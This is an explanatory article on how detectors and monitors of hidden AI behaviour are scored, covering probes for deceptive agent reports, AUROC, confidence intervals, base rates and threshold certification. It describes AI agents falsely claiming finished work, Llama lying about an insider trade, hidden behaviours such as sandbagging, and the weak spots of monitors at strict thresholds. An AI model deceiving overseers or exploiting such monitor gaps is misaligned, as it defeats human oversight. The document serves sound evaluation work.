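# Sample size and ground-truth labels in interpretability and model-auditing studies

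## How a detector of hidden model behaviour is scored

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, defines interpretability roughly as the effort to understand what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, beyond what its outputs alone reveal. Model auditing is the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI system, such as a chatbot secretly favouring one country or deliberately underperforming when tested. Researchers in both fields build detectors, which are methods that output a score or verdict on whether something has a given property. Some detectors work on transcripts, the written records of conversations or tasks. Others work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). An auditor may also have to reach a verdict on a whole model. For *AuditBench* (2026),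 Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and measured how often an AI investigator named the right behaviour. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in some runs it also had tools for inspecting the activations.

Papers about detectors of hidden model behaviour tend to put one impressive number in the abstract, such as 95% of deceptive answers caught. Readers need to know what the researchers counted, and on which examples, to interpret that number.

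### Training, calibration and test sets

Take an invented case. A company runs an AI agent that does office tasks and then reports back to the user. Now and then the agent claims to have finished work that it never did. An engineer at the company wants an alarm for these false reports and decides to build a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as its input. Most probes are linear. At a chosen layer of the network, every token has a list of several thousand activations, *h*. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

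score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The engineer averages these scores over all the tokens in the agent's report, so each transcript gets a single number. A high number means the activations resemble those from deceptive reports.

The weights come from the training set, a collection of transcripts that the engineer has already labelled deceptive or honest. A fitting procedure adjusts *w* and *b* until the deceptive transcripts score high and the honest ones low. Training sets can be crude. The one in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contained instructions to be dishonest but no actual deception. The researchers told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, then inserted a true statement as the model's answer and recorded the activations.

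A good score on the training set is weak evidence that a probe detects the intended property. Training adjusts thousands of weights, so the probe can fit accidents of those particular transcripts, such as a turn of phrase that happens to occur mostly in the deceptive ones. As Barez and colleagues explain, even success on new transcripts shows only that the property can be decoded from the activations. The model may not use that information, and the probe may be responding to something that merely correlates with the property.

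To turn the probe's scores into alarms, the engineer uses the calibration set to choose a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. If the set contains 100 fresh honest transcripts, the engineer places the threshold just below their highest score, so that one of the 100 would raise a false alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues similarly used Llama's answers to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that have little to do with deception, and set the threshold at the score that 99% of those answers stayed below.

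In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set the threshold differently for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They picked the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms. They call their calibration set a validation set, the more common name in machine learning. Their work informed the probes now running in Gemini.

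The test set is used last, and only to measure the detector's performance. No transcript in it should have been used to fit the weights or choose the threshold. If the engineer lowers the threshold slightly after seeing the test results and reports the improved figures, the test set has become a second calibration set, and no independent data remain for measuring performance. Kramár and colleagues kept every prompt out of more than one set. They also drew their test prompts from different distributions than the training and validation prompts, since a deployed probe will be run on traffic that its builders did not collect.

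Scoring also requires a ground-truth label for every test transcript, established without the detector's help. The detector's verdict is judged right or wrong by comparing it with this label. In the invented case, the engineer gets these labels by comparing each report with the log of what the agent did. In the arithmetic that follows, all these labels are assumed to be correct.

### Counting hits and false alarms

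The engineer's test set has 20 deceptive transcripts (the positives) and 200 honest ones (the negatives). The probe flags 19 of the positives and none of the negatives.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 200 | 201 |
| Total | 20 | 200 | 220 |

Five of the usual measures follow directly from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
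|---|---|---|
| Recall (also sensitivity or true positive rate) | Share of positives that the detector flags | 19/20 = 95% |
| False positive rate | Share of negatives that the detector flags | 0/200 = 0% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are positives | 19/19 = 100% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the detector gets right | 219/220 = 99.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity, where specificity is one minus the false positive rate | (95% + 100%)/2 = 97.5% |

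Recall depends only on the deceptive column, so adding a thousand honest transcripts would not change it. The false positive rate depends only on the honest column. Precision depends on both, so if a detector raises any false alarms, its precision varies with prevalence, the share of transcripts that are deceptive.

The false positive rate also depends on which negatives the researchers chose, and a paper can use more than one kind. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on situations in which Llama had a reason to lie. In one, the model acts as a stock trader, makes an illegal trade on inside information and then has to report the trade to its manager. At the threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the Alpaca answers, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers, depending on the situation. But it also often flagged honest answers in the same situations, including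 confessions of past misdeeds. The 1% rate applies to everyday chat, so anyone monitoring conversations about misconduct should expect a much higher one.

Accuracy is the most familiar of the five measures and the easiest to misread. Suppose the engineer throws the probe away and installs an alarm that never goes off. It gets all 200 honest transcripts right and all 20 deceptive ones wrong:

(0 + 200)/220 = 91%

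A detector that never flags a transcript scores 91% accuracy, because 91% of the transcripts in the test set are honest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) raises the general objection that a classifier can score high accuracy on unequal classes by favouring the majority. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, corrects for this. The detector that never flags anything has a recall of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip would get. In *Mind your prevalence!*, Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) recommend balanced accuracy for classifiers that predict the effects of chemical compounds, where test sets are often imbalanced, because its value does not depend on the mix of classes.

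Deceptive answers can also far outnumber honest ones. In one of the insider-trading tests, the manager writes back to ask directly whether the model knew about the merger beforehand. Llama nearly always kept lying, which left Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with 630 deceptive answers and 24 honest ones after they set aside two ambiguous answers. A detector that flagged every answer would be 96% accurate on this set, so they were right to report other measures.

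### Ranking and raising an alarm

One of those measures is AUROC, probably the commonest headline figure in papers on probes. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name that goes back to wartime radar. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it has a simpler meaning, though. Draw one positive and one negative at random. AUROC is the probability that the positive has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it this way, where S⁺ is the score of the random positive and S⁻ that of the random negative:

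AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

An AUROC of 1 means that every positive scores higher than every negative, and 0.5 is chance level. The formula has no threshold because it depends only on which of two scores is higher. Adding ten to every score would therefore leave AUROC unchanged.

A two-by-two table does not contain enough information to compute AUROC. The table records which side of one threshold each transcript fell on, whereas AUROC covers all possible thresholds. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* (2024) makes this point about such tables in general. In the invented case, the counts do narrow the range. The test set contains 20 × 200 = 4,000 pairs of one deceptive and one honest transcript, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the deceptive transcript scores higher, with ties counted as half. The 19 flagged transcripts are all deceptive and score above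 the threshold, while no honest transcript does, so 3,800 pairs are in the right order. The other 200 pairs involve the one deceptive transcript that the probe missed, which may have scored higher than every honest transcript or lower than all of them. AUROC is therefore between 0.95 and 1, and the engineer would need the scores to calculate it exactly.

An alarm receives transcripts one at a time and has to decide for each whether to interrupt someone, so it can't work by comparing pairs of transcripts, as AUROC does. Gao explains the difference by noting that an operator installs a score and a threshold, not an AUROC.

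*AgentDecept* (2026), by Zhang, Yan and colleagues, put AI agents under pressure during everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or cleaning up a mailbox, and compared the agents' reports with what they had done. The team fed transcripts from Gemini agents through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on that model's activations to detect explicit false claims. On 37 transcripts with such claims and 295 without, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. The same scores gave very different detection rates depending on the threshold. The probe caught 7 of the 37 when the threshold was set to raise a false alarm on 1% of neutral turns (single steps of a conversation), 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%.

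A nearly perfect ranking can go with a recall of 19% because AUROC averages over all the pairs, so a few high-scoring negatives hardly affect it, while a strict threshold has to sit above all but a few of the negatives. As a made-up example, suppose a different probe ranks the engineer's 200 honest and 20 deceptive transcripts correctly, except that four honest ones score above 15 of the deceptive ones. That puts 4 × 15 = 60 of the 4,000 pairs in the wrong order, for an AUROC of 0.985. If the engineer allows a false positive rate of at most 1%, or two honest transcripts, the threshold can go no lower than the third-highest honest score. The 15 deceptive transcripts fall below that, so recall is 5 out of 20, or 25%. At a false positive rate of 2%, the threshold can drop below all four high-scoring honest transcripts, and recall rises to 100%.

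Recall at a strict threshold is also sensitive to small changes in how a probe is set up. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used activations from two layers later in the network, their probe still separated deceptive from honest answers fairly well, but its recall at the 1% threshold fell to almost nothing in both insider-trading tests.

A detector can have a good ROC curve and still raise alarms that aren't useful. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn that readers easily draw too favourable a conclusion from an ROC curve when negatives far outnumber positives, and they recommend plotting precision against recall.

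The engineer's probe has 95% recall and no false alarms, but the recall is uncertain because it rests on only 20 transcripts. One more miss would have lowered it to 90%. The arithmetic above also assumed that the labels were correct for all 20 deceptive reports and all 200 honest ones. The engineer can check an office agent's reports against its log, but often the property at issue is an intention, which no log records. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they argue that the field does not yet have them.

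## What a small test set shows about recall, false alarms and precision

Even if all 220 of the engineer's labels are correct, the 20 deceptive transcripts are only a sample of the false reports the agent might write, and another 20 would probably have given a recall other than 95%. This variation, called sampling error, shrinks as the sample grows. Recall is measured only on the 20 deceptive transcripts. Precision is measured only on the flagged transcripts, as Anglin (2026) notes in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, and here there are 19 of them.

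A probe with a true recall well below 95% could have produced the engineer's result. A probe with 85% recall would catch at least 19 of 20 deceptive transcripts 18% of the time, and one with 80% recall would do so 7% of the time.

### Confidence intervals for a proportion

A confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The share that the procedure really achieves is its coverage. The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that a proportion measured on many independent cases varies around the true value roughly along a bell curve. If the observed proportion is p̂ and the number of cases is *n*, the interval is

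p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. For 19 out of 20, it is 4.9 percentage points, and the interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%, even though recall cannot exceed 100%. The interval is more misleading for a perfect score, even 3 out of 3, because the standard error is then zero. With no false alarms in 200 transcripts, p̂ is zero and the interval for the false positive rate runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the probe never raises a false alarm.

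The Wilson interval avoids the problem with a small change. Take each possible true rate *p* in turn, work out the standard error that *p* itself would imply, and keep *p* if the observed proportion lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two ends gives, with *z* = 1.96,

(p̂ + *z*²/2*n*)/(1 + *z*²/*n*) ± *z*/(1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

Since *z*² is nearly 4, the centre of the interval is close to the hit rate the engineer would get after adding two imaginary hits and two imaginary misses to the data. This moves the centre towards 50%, by less as *n* grows.

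The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, uses binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower end for the engineer's recall is 75.1%, because a probe with that recall would catch 19 or more out of 20 only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the recall at which a probe would catch 19 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but its intervals are somewhat wide.

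A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst believes before seeing the data. If every recall from 0% to 100% is equally likely under the prior, then the distribution after *k* hits and *m* misses is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *m*), which here is Beta(20, 2). The middle 95% of this distribution is a credible interval. Given the prior, the true recall has a 95% probability of lying inside it. People often mistakenly interpret confidence intervals this way.

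| Method | Recall (19 of 20) | False positive rate (0 of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation (CLT) | 85.4% to 104.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 0% to 1.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 75.1% to 99.9% | 0% to 1.8% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 76.2% to 98.8% | 0.01% to 1.8% |

The last three methods give nearly the same result. The engineer could conclude from any of them that the probe may be missing almost a quarter of false reports.

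### Which interval to use

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged AI researchers to report a standard error with every benchmark score and to calculate it using the central limit theorem. Most of the benchmarks in Miller's examples have thousands of questions, which is enough for the standard confidence interval based on this theorem to work well.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) on small test sets. They simulated the data, so they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of test results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often the intervals from several methods contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the 95% CLT intervals contained it 92.5%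 of the time, and the shortfall was larger for smaller datasets. For a single proportion, they recommend the Wilson interval or the Beta posterior. They found Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary.

The simulation slightly favors the Beta posterior because it draws the true accuracies from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew them from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals became too wide on small datasets, though this problem shrank fairly quickly with more data.

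The 92.5% coverage is an average over all accuracies, and the CLT does worst where a good detector falls, with a recall near 100% and a false positive rate near 0%. In Anglin's simulations of that region, with a true recall of 95%, the textbook interval contained the true value only 66% of the time when there were 20 positives, and 40% of the time when there were 10. The 40% is easy to verify, because a detector with 95% recall catches all 10 positives in about 60% of samples, and each time the interval shrinks to exactly 100% and misses the true value.

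Many researchers instead use the bootstrap, redrawing cases from the test set with replacement thousands of times and measuring how much the score varies. On small test sets, this can also produce an interval with zero width. If the original 200 transcripts contain no false alarms, no redrawn set will contain one either. In simulations with fewer than 100 cases, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting and, like Bowyer and colleagues, recommended the Wilson interval for single proportions. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for testing agents that operate a computer, because the textbook interval has zero width at 0% and 100%.

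There is less agreement about how to compare two systems on the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian method, whereas Arawjo found that an older non-Bayesian formula performed better in the worst case. With either method, small test sets can't separate detectors that perform similarly. Suppose a second probe catches 16 of the engineer's 20 deceptive transcripts, all among the 19 that the first probe caught, so the two disagree on three. If the probes were equally good, one of them would still catch all three one time in four. Miller estimates that, under plausible assumptions about how scores vary, reliably detecting a difference of three percentage points between two models takes about 970 independent questions.

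The engineer can also start with the margin of error they want for recall and calculate how many positives, here deceptive transcripts, the test set needs. According to Anglin, if the true recall is 95%, an interval of ten percentage points either side requires 31 positives, five points requires 93, and two and a half points requires 314. If one report in 1,000 is deceptive, the engineer would have to read about 93,000 randomly chosen reports to find 93 deceptive ones. That is a good reason to build scenarios that provoke deception, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did, although this method has its own difficulty, discussed below.

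### No false alarms in 200 transcripts

When an event never happens in the sample, a short formula called the rule of three gives an upper limit on how common it could be. Suppose the probe's true false positive rate is *f*. The chance that *n* independent honest transcripts all pass without an alarm is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

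For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is very close to −*f*, so

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

With 200 transcripts the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%. This is slightly lower than the upper ends of the intervals above because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while those intervals put 2.5% on each side.

The rule also applies to perfect recall. The probe in *AgentDecept* caught all 37 false claims at its loosest threshold, and 3/37 is 8%, so its true recall at that threshold could be as low as 92%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had only 24 honest answers in the test where the manager asks a follow-up question. A probe that flagged none of them might still have a false positive rate of 12%.

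The same equation can be solved for the number of negatives a researcher needs to claim, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is below some limit. If the test produces one false alarm instead of none, that number rises by more than half.

| Claimed limit on false positive rate | Negatives needed if there are no false alarms | Negatives needed if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
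| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The engineer's 200 honest transcripts therefore support a claim of "below 5%" but not "below 1%". An observed rate of 1% supports an even weaker claim, because two false alarms in 200 transcripts give a Wilson interval from 0.3% to 3.6%.

These are minimum numbers, and a researcher who plans for the minimum will often be disappointed. If the probe's true false positive rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, it still has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 299 honest transcripts.

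### Rows and independent units

All of these formulas assume that the cases are independent, but often they aren't. A researcher might write 20 scenarios in which a model has a reason to lie, collect 50 deceptive answers in each and report results on 1,000 transcripts. If the probe catches 900 of them, the Wilson formula with *n* = 1,000 gives an interval for recall of 88.0% to 91.7%.

That is far too confident. A probe that detects lies about an illegal trade will probably catch nearly all 50 answers in the trading scenario, and one that fails to detect lies about a missed deadline will miss most of the 50 there. After the first few answers from a scenario, the rest add little information. The researcher wants to know how the probe will do in new scenarios, and the data cover only 20 scenarios.

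Survey statisticians have long measured this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. When every group has *B* rows, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + ρ(*B* − 1)

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information. For 20 scenarios of 50 rows:

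| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rows in a scenario no more alike than any others) | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 |
| 1 (all rows in a scenario give the same result) | 50 | 20 |

Even a ρ of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size by five-sixths. At a ρ of 0.5, the Wilson interval for a recall of 90% runs from 77% to 96%.

Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks by calculating clustered standard errors. A clustered standard error adds a term to the ordinary one for each pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when both scores are above the average or both are below it. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one for DROP, a reading test with thousands of questions about 588 passages. The ratio was 1.9 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.1 for RACE-H, another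 reading test. Because the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance, Miller asks researchers to report the number of groups alongside the number of questions.

Clustered standard errors still depend on the CLT, though, so the number of groups has to be large. They are also still zero at a perfect score. In simulations of grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals fell short of their stated coverage on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy reached its stated coverage at every size they tried. Anglin's simpler remedy is to put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula, with a further reduction when there are few groups. Anglin also found that an interval that ignores the grouping, though reliable for independent texts, contained the true value only about 65% of the time when between 5 and 50 people each contributed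 about 30 texts and ρ was about 0.11.

If the probe catches all 1,000 answers, ρ can't be estimated because the results don't vary. It is then safer to count scenarios rather than answers. By the rule of three, if the probe succeeds in all 20 scenarios, its failure rate in new ones could still be as high as 15%.

Adding rows to each scenario helps less than adding scenarios. For 400 labelled texts, a true rate of 90% and a ρ of 0.1, Anglin calculates a margin of 4.3 percentage points if the texts come in groups of 10, and 9.3 points if they come in groups of 50. Miller makes a similar calculation for running the same question repeatedly. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the chance variation in which questions the researcher chose. In Miller's example, with questions spread evenly from very hard to very easy, unlimited repetition removes only two-thirds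 of the variance.

The right unit to count depends on the claim. Someone who will only ever run the probe in those 20 scenarios may reasonably count rows, but generalising to other models requires counting models, and many studies have only a handful. The engineer's own 20 deceptive transcripts may also not be independent. If they came from five office tasks, four from each, and ρ were 0.5, they would carry as much information as eight independent transcripts, and the lower end of the interval for recall would be about 61%.

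### Precision when deception is rare

The engineer also needs to know what share of the alarms will be real. All 19 alarms on the test set were real, a precision of 100%. But one in 11 test transcripts was deceptive, and the agent may lie much less often in actual use.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the model's reports is deceptive. Of the next 100,000 reports, 100 would be deceptive, and at 95% recall the probe would flag 95 of them. The test could not rule out a false positive rate of 1.5%, which would mean also flagging about 1,500 of the 99,900 honest reports. Precision would then be 95 out of roughly 1,595, or 6%.

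In general, with prevalence π, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, a share π*r* of all reports are correct alarms and a share (1 − π)*f* are false ones. Therefore

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

The true false positive rate could also be zero, in which case every alarm would be real. The test result is therefore compatible with any precision from 6% to 100%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the honest transcripts. Lowering recall to 76%, the bottom of its Wilson interval, reduces the lower limit on precision only from 6% to about 5%.

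The formula also implies that, for rare events, half of the alarms are real when the false positive rate is about equal to recall times prevalence, which here is just under 0.1%. To show that the probe does at least that well, the engineer would need to test it on more than 3,000 honest transcripts without a false alarm. Those transcripts would also have to resemble the reports that the agent writes at work.

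*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day. Two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, make the prevalence 2 in 100,000. If a system detects every intrusion and has a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% are. The detection rate matters much less. Reducing it from 100% to 70% lowers precision from 66% to 58% at the stricter false positive rate. The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson expected that a security officer who received so many false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

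How much this matters to the engineer depends on what happens after an alarm. 6% precision would be intolerable if each alarm shut the agent down. But if an alarm only sends the report to a reviewer, the reviewer reads about 1,600 reports instead of 100,000 and still sees 95 of the 100 deceptive ones.

### Balanced test sets and precision-recall curves

Researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives. This is a sensible use of a labelling budget for estimating recall and the false positive rate, but it makes precision look much better than it will be in practice. The table gives the precision of two imaginary probes, both with 95% recall.

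| Share of transcripts that are deceptive | False positive rate 1.5% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (balanced test set) | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 11 (the engineer's test set) | 86.4% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 39.0% | 90.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.0% | 48.7% |

On a balanced test set the two are almost impossible to tell apart. When one report in 1,000 is deceptive, an alarm from the second is eight times as likely to be real. A confidence interval around the test precision would not show this difference, because it applies to transcripts with the same proportion of deceptive cases as the test set. For 19 correct alarms out of 19, the Wilson interval on such transcripts runs from 83% to 100%.

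Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend the precision-recall curve, which shows false alarms that an ROC curve compresses into its left-hand edge. A detector that flags at random has a precision equal to the prevalence at every recall, so the curve also shows how much better than chance the alarms are. But the whole curve moves when the prevalence changes, so one drawn from a balanced test set is as misleading as any other precision figure from that set. The curve is most useful when the test cases are a random sample of the cases the detector will be used on.

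If they aren't, the researcher can recalculate precision at a realistic prevalence with the formula above, but this magnifies the effect of chance results among the negatives. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, 20 deceptive reports would come with about 20,000 honest ones, so each of the engineer's 200 honest transcripts represents about 100 honest reports. A single false alarm in the test would have cut the estimated precision from 100% to 16%.

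### Recall at very low false positive rates

Another option is to report recall at a false positive rate low enough to be useful, which keeps prevalence out of the headline figure. Privacy researchers made this change in work on membership inference, the task of telling whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They had mostly scored attacks by balanced accuracy or AUROC. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that such averages hide whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. In their example, one attack identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, and another is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

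Real attacks showed the same pattern. One simple method guesses that an image was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier, using 25,000 images from the training data and 25,000 others. Its balanced accuracy was 60%, modestly better than chance. But among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where its guesses should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its recall was 0%. A different attack had lower overall accuracy but did better at such strict thresholds, so which attack looked stronger depended on the measure.

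Carlini and colleagues therefore asked for recall at false positive rates of 0.1% or less and an ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which spread out the low end. They preferred this to precision and recall because the share of members in the population is often unknown. *LeakBoost* (2026), which describes a newer attack, calls this emphasis on low false positive rates the convention in recent work and treats the full AUROC as supplementary.

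The prevalence of deception in deployed models is just as uncertain, so the same measure would suit deception probes, but it requires many negatives. A false positive rate of 0.1% means 25 false alarms among 25,000 images from outside the training data, which is enough to set a threshold with some confidence, but an average of only 0.2 among the engineer's 200 honest transcripts.

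## Setting an alarm threshold from a small calibration set

The engineer set the probe's threshold just below the highest score among 100 honest transcripts. If that sample happens to include no unusually high scorers, the threshold will be too low, and the probe will raise more false alarms in use than it did in calibration.

### The highest of 20 scores

Suppose the engineer had only 20 honest transcripts for calibration and set the alarm to go off for any score above the highest of the 20. The false positive rate on those transcripts would be 0% for any detector, even one that outputs random numbers, so it is no evidence about the probe.

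If the 20 honest transcripts and the next one come independently from the same population and no scores tie, each of the 21 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new transcript raises a false alarm exactly when its score is the highest, so the expected future false-alarm rate is 1/21, or 4.8%.

This is an average over all the sets of 20 transcripts the engineer could have collected, and the true rate for a particular set can be much higher. It exceeds a value *q* only if none of the 20 transcripts came from the top-scoring share *q* of the population, which has probability (1 − *q*)²⁰. So the true rate has a 36% chance of being above 5% and a 12% chance of being above 10%.

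With 100 transcripts, the expected future false-positive rate is 1/101, almost the same as the 1% the engineer observed. Moving the threshold from just below the highest score to just above it would change the observed rate from 1% to 0% but leave the future rate practically the same. The true rate has a 37% chance of being above 1% and about a 5% chance of being above 3%. The table shows how this uncertainty shrinks as the calibration set grows, assuming independent negatives and a threshold that flags exactly 1% of them.

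| Calibration negatives | Negatives flagged | Range of the true false positive rate in 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

### How many negatives certify a threshold

An engineer who needs a guarantee can turn the calculation around. Let α be the highest acceptable false positive rate, often called the false-alarm budget, and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The safest threshold that the data can support is the highest score among the *m* calibration negatives. Its true false positive rate exceeds α with probability (1 − α)ᵐ, so the engineer needs

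(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ

*m* × log(1 − α) ≤ log δ

*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The inequality flips in the last step because log(1 − α) is negative. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the minimum is 29 negatives for a 10% budget, 59 for a 5% budget and 299 for a 1% budget. With fewer negatives, no threshold qualifies. Raising the threshold above the highest observed score doesn't help without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, because the unseen high scores could be anywhere. With 100 transcripts, the engineer can certify a rate of 3% but not 1%.

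Setting a threshold and testing a fixed one use the same equation, so the minimums for 5% and 1% are the same, but the engineer needs separate transcripts for setting and testing.

A threshold at the top of the negative scores may miss many positives, but with more negatives the threshold can be lower. Gao uses a standard result: if the threshold is the *r*th highest of *m* independent negative scores, the true share of negatives above it follows a Beta(*r*, *m* − *r* + 1) distribution. Ties only make the guarantee more cautious, provided the alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold. The engineer picks the largest *r* for which the 95th percentile of this distribution is within the budget. For a 5% budget, that is the highest score out of 69, the second highest out of 100 or the twelfth highest out of 372. A threshold certified at 5% can therefore flag only 1% of the calibration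 negatives when there are 100, but 3% when there are 372.

### False alarms per task

The formula counts independent negatives, and each should be the thing that a false alarm interrupts. For an agent this is usually a whole task, which may contain many steps that the probe scores separately. If the probe flags each harmless step with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of ten steps is

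1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If an alarm goes off on 5% of steps and the steps are independent, a 20-step task has a 64% chance of setting it off at least once. Steps in the same task tend to resemble each other, so the real figure is often lower. Gao points out that for 10-step tasks, the 5% rate per step only shows that between 5% of tasks (if the same tasks set off the alarm at every step) and 50% of tasks (if no task sets it off twice) will set off the alarm.

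Gao's remedy is to take the highest score in each harmless task and set the threshold using those maximums. Each task then counts as one calibration negative, so 1,000 steps from 20 tasks give only 20 negatives, which is too few to certify even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at Reflection AI to detect misuse of the company's model Beam for cyberattacks. An LLM judge had divided each test transcript into chunks, such as a request or an action. The probe flagged 0.8% of the chunks in wholly harmless transcripts, but 5.4% of the transcripts themselves. The team had set the threshold on whole transcripts because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

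### An audit of four monitoring problems

Gao applied the certification procedure to four problems, comparing monitors that used visible text, activations or both.

| Problem | What the monitor predicts | What counts once | Calibration negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | An input | 69 |
| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | A request | 372 |
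| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output | A security case with ten attempts | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | A task template | 23 |

For each problem, Gao fitted the monitors on one set of cases, certified thresholds for budgets of 5% and 10% on another, and then measured false alarms and recall on a test set. Gao decided before looking at recall at these thresholds that a monitor had to reach 80% recall at both budgets. In AgentDojo, a case counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt set off the monitor and as a catch if any harmful attempt did, so the same case could count as both.

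| Problem and monitor | AUROC | False alarms and recall, 5% budget | False alarms and recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, text and activations | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR, text and activations | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo, activations at the last token | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| AgentDojo, activations averaged over the request | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
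| ST-WebAgentBench, activations at the last token | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

No monitor met the requirement, but the reasons differed. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 negatives, which was too few. Even a threshold at the highest of their scores would have had a 9% chance of an actual false positive rate above 10%, and Gao allowed only a 5% chance. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao recorded this as an abstention because a monitor that never raises an alarm has a false positive rate of zero, which could be mistaken for success.

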